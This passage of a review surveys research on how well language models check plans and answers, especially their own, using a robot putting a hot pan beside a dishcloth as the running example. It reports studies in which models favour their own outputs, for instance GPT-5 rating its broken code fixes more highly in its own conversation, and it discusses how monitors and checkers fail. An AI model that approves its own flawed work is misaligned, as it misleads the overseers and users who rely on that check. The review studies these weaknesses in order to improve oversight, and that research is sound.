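Including the written rules of the domain added about five points. This can't account for much of the difference from the 2023 result, because Valmeekam and colleagues also gave their checker the rules, though in English. Adding eight solved examples of checking only raised the final score from 79.5% to 79.7%. Examples in the planning prompt did help, but by improving the first plan rather than the checking.

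The 2023 result therefore depended partly on the prompts, which also made a large difference with InversePrompt. Gemma's failure on blocks suggests that a model must also be capable enough to follow the procedure.

### Newer models

GPT-5 judges the validity of small formal plans almost perfectly. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 plans from PlanBench, a public collection of planning problems, and asked whether each plan was valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time. GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time, even with its reasoning effort set to "low".

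GPT-4o wrongly accepted about 3% of the invalid plans and wrongly rejected 32% of the valid ones. For GPT-5, both rates were about half a percent or less. These rates are calculated from the precision and recall in the paper. GPT-4o was thus a strict checker here, unlike GPT-4, which was lenient in the blocks loop.

This is the best result in the literature on plan checking, but the plans came from the collection, not from GPT-5. A model may find errors more easily in plans it didn't write. The problems were also small. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, and their shortest solutions take at most 16 steps (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*).

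Their own problems involve up to 477 blocks and more than 1,000 steps. On 360 new tasks of eight kinds, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, GPT-5 solved 205, and the strongest conventional planning program solved 234. GPT-4.1 had solved 20 and GPT-3.5 none. The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, and GPT-4's record as a checker is a poor guide to what current models can do.

GPT-5 still failed to produce a valid plan for 155 of those tasks. These failures would be well suited to testing whether GPT-5 can detect errors in its own plans in a fresh conversation. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to discard invalid plans and did not have the models check them.

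Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on their own answers, though not on plans. The clearest gains came on satisfiability problems, in which the model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. A solution can be hard to find, but checking one only requires going through the conditions. Reviewing its answers raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. Across the five models, reviewing removed about two thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

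Self-correction was much less useful on a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate how easily an answer to each kind of question could be checked. Self-correction tended to help more on the kinds rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

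A checker may also have fewer errors to find when the planner is good. Gemini's strongest models gained little from a second check on most of the tasks, and Lu and colleagues found that advanced reasoning models gained very little from verifying their own solutions. Such models may already check their work while producing it. If so, the remaining mistakes are ones the internal check missed, and a second check by the same model has only the hardest cases left to find.

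### From blocks to kitchens

Blocksworld has complete rules, so a plan can fail only by breaking a precondition or missing the goal. There is no complete list of the ways a plan can fail in a kitchen.

If a model checked the kitchen plan with the hot pan and the dishcloth by Bohnet and colleagues' procedure, it would reject the plan at step 5, because the cabinet must be open before the robot can put a mug in it. But it would find no error at step 3, where the robot puts down the pan. The robot is holding the pan and the counter has room, so the preconditions for placing an object are met, and the model would write "pan on counter". VAL would also accept step 3. A checker could therefore agree with VAL about every plan and still let the robot put a hot pan down beside a cloth.

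Someone could add a rule about hot pans and cloths, but a complete set of such rules is hard to write. Language models can help, but a person still needs to check the rules they write. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which model-written PDDL usually had correct syntax but expressed the intended problem only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

GPT-5 did better in a test where Ramani and colleagues had it translate plans into a formal model for a program to check, but about 7% of its translations gave no usable verdict. On the rest, the program's verdict was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 99.6% when GPT-5 judged the plans directly. Some translations passed the program's check without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do.

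Household actions also have messier effects than moving blocks. In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) studied which domains allow a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to learn plan checking from short plans and apply it to longer ones. They prove that it can do so if every action always changes every fact listed in its effects. Blocksworld meets this condition. For example, picking up a block always turns an empty hand into a full one, so a checker can tell whether the hand is empty by counting how often the plan has filled and emptied it.

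Counting no longer works if an action may change nothing, such as closing a door that is already closed. The checker then has to find the last action that affected the door. Checking is harder still when an action's effect depends on the circumstances. Sarrof and colleagues give the example of a robot whose battery runs down when it picks up a heavy ball but not a light one. Similarly, putting down a pan is dangerous only if the pan is hot and something nearby can burn. Sarrof and colleagues prove that some domains with these features are beyond what a transformer should be able to learn in this way. A model that writes out the state after every action may get around the limit, but it has to include the right facts, such as whether there is a dishcloth near the pan.

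For these reasons, the good results on formal plans probably carry over best to finding missing steps and unmet goals, if the checker has an accurate description of the room. They are much weaker evidence that a checker can find hazards. No equivalent of VAL exists for hazards, so researchers have to build them into a simulator or ask people to label unsafe plans. A danger that nobody thought of will be missing from both the score and the checker's rules.

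## Why would a model accept its own mistakes?

In the kitchen plan, the robot puts a hot pan down beside a dishcloth. The model that wrote this step could later approve it when it checks the plan, for at least four possible reasons.

The model may lack a fact that it needs for both jobs, such as how long a pan stays hot.

A model may misread the scene or the request the same way twice. Given a photograph of the kitchen, it might mistake a folded dishcloth for a heatproof mat, and a second call with the same photograph could easily repeat the mistake.

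A model may favour text that resembles its own, a tendency researchers call self-preference. A plan it wrote has the wording and level of detail it tends to produce, so the model may rate the plan highly regardless of what happens when the robot carries it out.

Or the model may approve a plan because the conversation marks it as the model's own work. It would then accept five steps that appear in its own earlier turn but reject the same steps if a user pasted them in.

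An approval looks the same whichever of these causes is behind it. Researchers tell them apart by keeping the mistake constant and changing something else, such as where the text appears or which author is named in the prompt.

### The same error in a different place

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserted identical errors into either the model's own reply or the user's message. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 in the user's message, but let it stand when it was inserted into the model's own reply and the model continued from there. The model must therefore have known the right answer.

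Tsui calls the gap a self-correction blind spot and calculates it like this:

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in the model's own reply ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The 14 open models tested had an average blind spot of 64.5%. None of them were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The errors ranged from trivial mistakes to faulty steps in difficult mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

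Reasoning models had a small blind spot or even a negative one. Tsui traces the difference to training data. Training examples for reasoning models are full of words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", which ordinary training examples rarely contain. Adding "Wait" after the wrong answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Most of these errors were planted, however, and the results were very different for mistakes the models had made themselves. When Tsui moved those mistakes into the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They failed to correct the remaining nine tenths or so, whether the mistakes appeared in their own output or the user's message.

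The most likely reason is that a planted error is often one the model would never have made, while a natural error tends to occur where the model lacks knowledge. Tsui is more cautious and calls the remainder ambiguous. The test also requires more than checking does, because the model must reach the right answer, not just reject the wrong one. Even so, this is the best evidence that missing knowledge explains many of the mistakes a model accepts. It comes from mathematical and factual questions, so the share of accepted mistakes that missing knowledge explains could be quite different for robot plans.

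### Sticking to an earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then let it answer again, usually after showing it a response supposedly from another model. The prompt sometimes showed Gemma's first answer and sometimes replaced it with "xx".

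Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden but only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, the gap disappeared (31.3% hidden, 33.2% visible). Seeing the answer therefore made Gemma more likely to keep it only when the answer was presented as its own.

This attachment has limits. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced Gemma's first answer with the wrong one in a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. Gemma also overreacted to criticism. When its first answer was hidden and another model disagreed, its confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as the standard rule for updating probabilities would justify. A planner that behaves like this might give up a good plan after a checker wrongly rejects it.

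Code review is closer to plan checking. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write fixes for real software bugs and rate how likely each was to be correct. They then ran tests to find out which fixes worked. The scores below give the chance that GPT-5 rated a working fix above a broken one.

| Where GPT-5 rated its own fix | Working fix rated higher |
|---|---|
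| In a fresh conversation, with the fix in the user's message | 99% |
| In the turn after it wrote the fix | 92% |
| In the same reply as the fix | 89% |

Ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, which is the wrong direction for a safety check. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99% on GPT-5's fixes, even when the prompt made them look like Claude's own earlier work. On this task, then, a fresh conversation with the same model worked as well as another vendor's model.

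The bias mostly disappeared when models rated work they had not written. A builder who tests a checker on stock examples and then runs it inside the planner's conversation would therefore overestimate how well it works. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias, so Tsui's good results for reasoning models may not extend to rating finished work.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found less benefit from a fresh conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. It found 27.1% of the errors in a fresh conversation and 28.3% in the original one. On a combined score that also penalises false alarms, the fresh conversation scored 28.6% and the original 27.1%, a gap that chance could explain. The fresh conversation clearly beat only a second review in the original conversation, which scored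 21.7%.

This is weak evidence. Song discarded one run because he could not verify its records, and the advantage over a single review would have been statistically significant with that run included. But the fresh reviews still missed nearly three quarters of the errors, so the conversation can't have been the main reason the model missed them.

### Do models favour their own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied self-preference in news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They found that models could recognise their own summaries to some extent, and that models that recognised them better also preferred them more strongly. But a good model may be right to prefer its own summaries, because they may really be better.

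Later researchers tried to avoid this by counting only the cases in which a judge preferred its own worse answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this still isn't enough. A judge that got a question wrong probably finds that question hard, so it may also be bad at judging other models' answers to it. Their control works as follows:

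1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's.
2. Measure how strongly the judge favours its own answer over the reference answer.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the reference, and measure again.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first.

The judge has no answer of its own in step 3, so any preference it shows there must have another cause. Only the difference can count as self-preference. The table shows a few of the results, with the third column calculated from the other two.

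| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, general knowledge | 46.8% | 39.5% | +7.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, code | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 40.8% | 42.4% | −1.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

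Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers with this control, making 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured before. On news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' worse summaries more than their own. Some self-preference remained, especially in larger models, though a few of the figures for those models are based on only 20 to 60 questions.

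The control separates a judge that favours its own answers from one that can't tell which answer is better, but it doesn't make self-checking safe. Llama 3.1 70B still gave 47% of its vote to its own worse answers, and a robot would put the pan beside the cloth whatever the reason for the approval. The right remedy does depend on the reason. Removing every trace of authorship would eliminate about 7 of those 47 points, and eliminating the other 40 would require a judge that is more accurate at picking the better answer.

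Plan checkers usually give a verdict on one plan instead of choosing between two. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested such verdicts. In their test, a judge model marks whether an output meets a single requirement, and a program determines the correct answer. They divided each judge's false-acceptance rate on its own outputs by its average rate on outputs from unrelated model families, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal.

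For simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the 12 judges were clearly above 1. For code, eight judges were clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.78 and GPT-5's was 20, although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on code were correct.

The ratio of 20 probably reflects differences in test difficulty as well as favouritism. The tests that GPT-5's own code fails are probably the ones GPT-5 finds hardest, and it might misjudge them whoever wrote the code. Weaker models also fail easier tests, where GPT-5 can spot the fault. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the 20 is a ratio of error rates without that control.

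That ratio matters to someone building a robot, whatever its cause. GPT-5 was excellent at checking other models' code but far worse at catching its own failures, and its 97% accuracy did not reveal this. The model that writes a robot's plans could have the same weakness when it checks them, even without any favouritism.

Models also differ in whether they favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers of about equal quality, showing each pair in both orders. They measured how often a judge consistently chose its own answer, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. The extremes were LongCat-Flash-Chat, at 31 percentage points in its own favour,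 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 23 points against. Because the answers were about equally good, these figures measure a judge's preference rather than how many errors it misses.

### What an author's label does

A model that favours its own work could be reacting to the text or to being told who wrote it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by removing the models' own writing. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and then all ten judged the selections. When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, they showed no self-preference after the researchers adjusted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was.

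Chae and colleagues then labelled selections as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale with the "own" label, and its actual source had no measurable effect. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Six of them scored selections higher with the "own" label than with no label, and lower with the "another" label than with no label.

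Khullar and colleagues conclude that stating the author matters very little. In their test on insecure code, different statements about the author typically moved a model's average rating by no more than half a point out of ten. The shifts in both studies are less than a tenth of the scale, so the results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Labels may also matter more for stories, which have no right answer, than for code.

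A follow-up study used research proposals, which are a little closer to robot plans. Labeling a proposal as the model's own raised its overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. A model that believes it wrote a plan might therefore be slightly stricter about whether the robot can carry it out. The effect is too small to rely on, but a builder can easily delete a phrase like "the plan you generated before", which the CAPSafe prompt contains.

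RuleGraph withholds the planner's explanation from the judge, which is different from hiding the planner's name. An explanation can mislead any judge, including another vendor's model.

### Misreading the same scene twice

There is much less evidence on shared misreading. The closest study, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 models that take in images. The models wrote captions for 4,500 photographs, and each then scored all the captions. Even after the researchers adjusted for how generous each judge was and how good each model's captions were, all 12 models rated their own captions more favourably than the other judges' scores would predict.

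In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook some wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the other models gave this caption a lower score than usual. Gemini gave it 1 out of 1, well above its average of 0.76 for its own captions.

A checker could make the same kind of mistake about the dishcloth. But Gemini may have given the caption full marks because it saw beehives again, or only because the wording resembled its own. To test this, another model could reword the caption and keep the beehives. If Gemini still gave it full marks, misreading would be the better explanation.

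Koyama and colleagues also found that some models favoured captions from related models. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, gave high ratings to captions from two of its successors, which had inherited parts of its training. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other's captions, despite coming from different vendors. The researchers couldn't explain why, because GPT-4o's design and training data aren't public. If models from two vendors learned from similar pictures and captions, they could also make the same mistakes, such as taking a dishcloth for a mat.

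### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different predictions about three common remedies. "Hidden author" means removing any statement of who wrote the plan and changing nothing else. The predictions assume the checker has both the photograph and the plan.

| Why the model approves the hot pan | Fresh conversation | Hidden author | Model from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
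| It doesn't know how long a pan stays hot | No help | No help | Helps if the other model knows |
| It takes the cloth for a heatproof mat | Little help, because the same model reads the same photograph | No help | Helps if the other model recognises the cloth |
| It favours text that resembles its own | Little help, because the wording stays the same | Little help, unless someone also rewords the plan | Helps if the two models write differently |
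| The conversation marks the plan as its own | Helps | Helps a little, but the plan must also move out of the model's own turn | Helps, but perhaps no more than a fresh conversation |

Only missing knowledge and shared misreading require a checker that knows or perceives different things from the planner. A builder can address the other two causes more easily, by moving the plan to a fresh conversation and rewording it. If another vendor's model checks the plan in a fresh conversation while the planner's own model checks it in the original one, some of the other model's advantage may come from the fresh conversation.

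## Does a checker from another family catch more errors?

Lu and colleagues ran the largest comparison of self-checking with checking by other models, using 37 open models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. The nine problem sets covered school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic formulas, matrix multiplication, and questions on science, social science and everyday knowledge. None of the problems involves a robot, but every answer is clearly right or wrong, so the researchers could count the mistakes each checker missed.

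### Who checked whom

In each pair, one model (the solver) answers a problem and a checker judges the answer. Lu and colleagues sorted the pairs into three settings: a model judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, or those of models from all the other families. In the last two settings, a checker's score is an average over many solvers.

The prompt always presents the answer as a student's, even when the checker wrote it. So when a checker approves its own answer, the reason can't be that the conversation labels the answer as its own.

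Lu and colleagues count the raw and further-trained (post-trained) versions of a model as separate families. Their "DeepSeek" family consists of Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own R1 model, so three of the four post-trained families are based on Alibaba's Qwen. The fourth is Meta's Llama 3. Many "cross-family" pairs therefore combine related models, and the averages may understate the difference that another vendor's model would make.

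### Verifier gain

A checker's accuracy doesn't show how much it improves the answers that get through. Lu and colleagues measure that with verifier gain. Suppose the solver tries again each time the checker rejects its answer, and stops at the first answer the checker accepts. The chance that this final answer is correct is the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct:

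precision = (a × t) ÷ (a × t + (1 − a) × f)

Here *a* is the share of the solver's answers that are correct, *t* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and *f* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Verifier gain is the improvement over using no checker:

verifier gain = precision − a

If 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the checker accepts 54 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, then 54 of the 74 answers it accepts are correct. Its precision is 73%, a gain of 13 points over the original 60%. Only the number of false acceptances changes in the table.

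| Wrong answers accepted, out of 40 | Precision | Verifier gain | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93.1% | +33.1 points | 90% |
| 10 | 84.4% | +24.4 points | 84% |
| 20 | 73.0% | +13.0 points | 74% |
| 36 | 60.0% | 0 | 58% |
| 40 | 57.4% | −2.6 points | 54% |

With 36 false acceptances, the checker accepts 90% of both the correct and the wrong answers. Its approval therefore doesn't help the user judge whether an answer is correct, even though more than half of its verdicts are right.

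The formula assumes unlimited attempts. To test it on a shorter process, Lu and colleagues ran all 144 solver-checker pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem. The predicted gains matched the actual gains more closely at ten attempts than at three. A robot limited to two or three new plans would probably gain less than the formula predicts.

Verifier gain also doesn't measure the extra work caused by false rejections. A checker that accepted 27 correct answers and 10 wrong ones would have the same 73% precision as the one in the example, but the robot would have to write twice as many plans to get one accepted.

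### What happened across families

Models gained least from checking themselves and usually gained most from a checker in another family. The pattern was clearest for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models, which gained almost nothing from self-checking. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more from self-checking.

Models that solved more problems also gave more correct verdicts overall. However, they tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, and slightly fewer from models in other families.

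Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' answers were by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. The checker accepted more wrong answers when its own answers were more similar to the solver's. This held within and across families, and across families the gain also fell as similarity rose.

Reasoning post-training, which rewards a model for working its way to correct answers, made Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models accept more of their own wrong answers and reduced their gain from self-checking. But it increased their gain from checking other families' answers, especially for Qwen3.

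Lu and colleagues hypothesized that reasoning models already check their work while solving. To test this, they searched the solvers' answers for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "reconsider". These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

This fits the hypothesis but is only a rough test, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and the four families differ in many other ways. A better test would prevent a reasoning model from checking its work while it reasons, then measure whether a second pass helped more.

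### Is the other model simply stronger?

Differences in ability could explain a good part of these results without any effect of family.

One reason is that a checker can gain less when the solver makes few mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, regardless of the solver. Its gain is 14.5 points if the solver is right 40% of the time, but only 4.2 points if the solver is right 90% of the time. When a strong model checks itself, all the answers come from a strong solver. Its cross-family score is an average that includes much weaker solvers, so it has more room to gain.

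Strong solvers also make mistakes that are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3 32B. Nearly all the checkers caught fewer errors as the solvers became stronger, so this gap doesn't show that Qwen models are blind to Qwen's mistakes. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas a strong model tends to carry an early slip through an otherwise consistent argument.

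These two effects could produce much of what Lu and colleagues found. As a model improves, its own mistakes become rarer and harder to detect, so it gains less from checking itself. The other families' mistakes stay the same, and the improved model catches more of them. The same effects could explain much of the results for reasoning post-training, which also made the models much better solvers.

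The similarity result is harder to explain away. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with another measure, the probability a checker assigns to the solver's text, and adjusted for how predictable each solver's text was to all the checkers. Checkers that found the text more predictable still accepted more wrong answers. The adjustment mostly compares different checkers on the same solver, so it largely removes differences in how hard each solver's mistakes are to spot. It doesn't remove differences between the checkers themselves, such as how lenient they are.

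### Tests with stronger models

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and one another's solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. All three were best at catching the errors of Claude, the weakest of them. GPT-5 and Gemini were both worst at catching Gemini's errors, so GPT-5 caught its own mistakes better than Gemini's. This is the opposite of what we would expect if models were simply better at checking another vendor's work.

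In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested models from two families on 86 competition problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of the problems. When it had to choose among its own eight answers, it picked a correct one on only 41.9% of the problems. This gap, the "cliff" of the title, was wider for the better solver of the two.

Compared with self-selection, a stronger checker from another family raised the share of correct choices by 3.5 points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points. On 86 problems, those are differences of only three and two correct choices, and either could be due to chance. In this small sample, switching to another family did not make up for the checker being weaker.

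A second model seemed to help more in Song's experiment with planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But on the 29 items where Song could compare them, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from using GPT-5.4 rather than from combining two models.

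There was some sign of a real difference between the models. Two Claude reviews shared about 52% of their combined findings, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review shared 46%. Claude caught between 29 and 56 of the 150 errors depending on the run, and the 42.7% includes its best run.

A strong outside checker can also fail badly. In *SIEVE*, Kim used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to check school mathematics answers from six smaller models. Gemini accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from Gemma 4 models. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, so they may have the same blind spots, or the wrong answers may have been unusually convincing. A test with only one outside checker can't show which explanation is right.

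### Separating family from ability

The clearest way to separate the two is to have every model check every other model's mistakes. Suppose models A and B each write plans, and each then judges all the wrong ones. The percentages in this invented example are false acceptances:

| Wrong plans written by | Checker A accepts | Checker B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 40% |

A builder whose planner is A would halve the false acceptances by switching from checker A to checker B, because B is the better checker. Its false acceptance rate is 20 points lower than A's on both sets of plans. There is no evidence here that changing family itself helps, since the models accept an average of 40% of their own wrong plans and 40% of each other's. If B instead accepted 60% of its own wrong plans, the average for self-checking would be 50%, and the 10-point difference would be evidence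 that using another model helps in itself.

*Verification Mirage* used a larger version of this design with medical images. Six models each judged all six models' wrong answers, about 20,000 in total, without being told who wrote them. The researchers then fitted a formula that works roughly like this:

tendency to accept a wrong answer = checker's leniency + how convincing that solver's mistakes are + an extra amount if the checker and solver are the same model

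The formula also allows for differences between datasets and questions. The extra amount was positive for all six models and multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong answer by 2.3 to 8.5. At those rates, a checker that would accept half of another model's comparable mistakes would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

This is the best evidence that models are worse at catching their own mistakes, even after allowing for differences in ability. Favouritism may not be the cause, because when the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A model that wrongly detects a fracture will accept "fracture" as an answer, and may still reject a different mistake by another model.

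The study does not show how different the checker has to be. Two of its six models, Gemma and MedGemma, are related, but its formula has no separate term for related models. The models were also small, with about four to eight billion parameters. A robot planner that misreads a camera image could well have the same problem, but we can't estimate the size of the effect in kitchens from results on medical images.

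An experiment to isolate the effect of model family on checking robot plans would need to give every checker the same wrong plans, the same description or photograph of the room, and the same prompt in a fresh conversation. It should also allow each checker the same number of calls and a similar amount of reasoning, and compare the checkers at equal rates of false rejection.

Ability is the hardest thing to match when comparing checkers. A study can choose checkers that do equally well on plans from an unrelated third model, or include a same-family checker as strong as the one from the other vendor. If a larger Gemini model catches as many of a small Gemini planner's mistakes as an equally capable GPT model does, the builder needs a stronger checker but can stay within the same family. Models of similar ability can still have different weaknesses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics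 in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that leading checkers from three vendors had only 16% to 21% of their errors in common.

### Are hazards more like logic or facts?

The gain from a checker also depends on the task. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, checking helped most with school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic formulas. It helped less with questions on science, social science and everyday knowledge. Self-checking brought little gain on any of these tasks.

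The satisfiability problems in Stav and colleagues' tests, like Sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to solve. Checking the answer to a factual question is often no easier than producing it, because both take the same knowledge. The models also had no easier way to check a matrix product than to calculate it again.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar contrast in self-checking. On factual questions, Qwen2 models of every size gained less than one percentage point. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model gained 17 points from a starting score of about 9%. The smaller models gained nothing on the puzzles, so even an easy check requires a model that can carry it out.

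A checker can find a missing step in a robot's plan by going through the actions one by one, much as it would check a Sudoku. Recognising that a hot pan may set fire to a dishcloth seems closer to factual recall. This distinction is inferred from the kinds of task, and none of these experiments tested it. If it is right, a second look by the same model would help less with hazards than with missing steps, and a checker from another family would help with hazards only if it knew the relevant fact.

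More recent work makes the contrast less sharp. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models and found that the models learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 showed the same gap on old basketball scores. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. However, the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, and GPT-5.4 might accept its own wrong guesses more often.

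The models could do both for facts that appear very often in the training data, and neither for facts that appear very rarely. A cloth near a hot pan is a familiar danger, so a planner that overlooks it may still recognise it when asked directly. Perhaps only some models know about less familiar hazards, such as two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed.

A checker from another family could be useful even if it is weaker overall. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on factual questions, and Gemini 3 Flash did better overall. But when the two disagreed about a false statement, GPT-5.4 was right about 29% of the time.

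## How independent are the errors of models from different vendors?

A checker from another vendor catches a planner's mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake. If models from different companies failed on unrelated cases, very few mistakes would get past both the planner and the checker. Researchers test whether failures are related by giving many models the same questions and comparing which ones they get wrong.

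### How often two models fail together

Suppose a planner and a checker look at the same 100 kitchen scenes, and each would misjudge the danger in 10 of them. The checker approves a bad plan if it would have made the same misjudgement, and rejects it otherwise. Then the bad plans that get through are those for scenes that both models misjudge.

Their number depends on the planner's failure rate *p*, the checker's failure rate *q*, and the correlation *r* between their errors. The correlation is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula:

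chance that both fail = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

The first term is how often two models with independent errors would both fail by chance. The second is the extra overlap from shared errors. If each model fails 10% of the time, the first term is 1% and the second is *r* times 9%, so even a moderate correlation contributes more joint failures than chance does.

The table applies the formula to two correlations from *Beyond Self-Checking*, which describes Sup, a system that combines several vendors' models. The paper reports a correlation of 0.54 for models from different families and 0.77 for models from the same family. The 10% failure rates are invented, so the table's results are illustrative and were not measured on robot planners.

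| Correlation between errors | Both models fail | Planner's mistakes that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.54 | 5.9% | 59% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% | 79% |

Lowering the correlation between the models' errors from 0.77 to 0.54 stops about a quarter of the bad plans that would otherwise get through. But nearly six times as many still get through as would if the errors were independent.

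A higher failure rate in the checker can cancel the advantage of lower correlation. If the checker with the 0.54 correlation misjudged 20 scenes instead of 10, both models would fail together 8.5% of the time, which is worse than with the more correlated checker. If it misjudged only five, they would fail together 4% of the time.

### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards on which the models had answered the same multiple-choice exam questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

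When two models on the Helm leaderboard, which covers 71 models, both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, which covers 349 models and where most questions have nine wrong options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict.

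The 60% measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it can't be used as the correlation in the joint-failure formula. A plan checker that only accepts or rejects can also miss a hazard for a different reason than the planner did, and the robot would still carry out the bad plan. The leaderboard results are evidence that models share misconceptions, but they don't show how many bad plans would get past a checker.

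Kim and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates how much each feature of a pair of models adds to their agreement when the other features stay the same. In the table, "much more accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model. The last row is the sum of the separate effects of each model's accuracy and the extra effect of both being accurate.

| Feature of the pair | Added agreement, HuggingFace | Added agreement, Helm |
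|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
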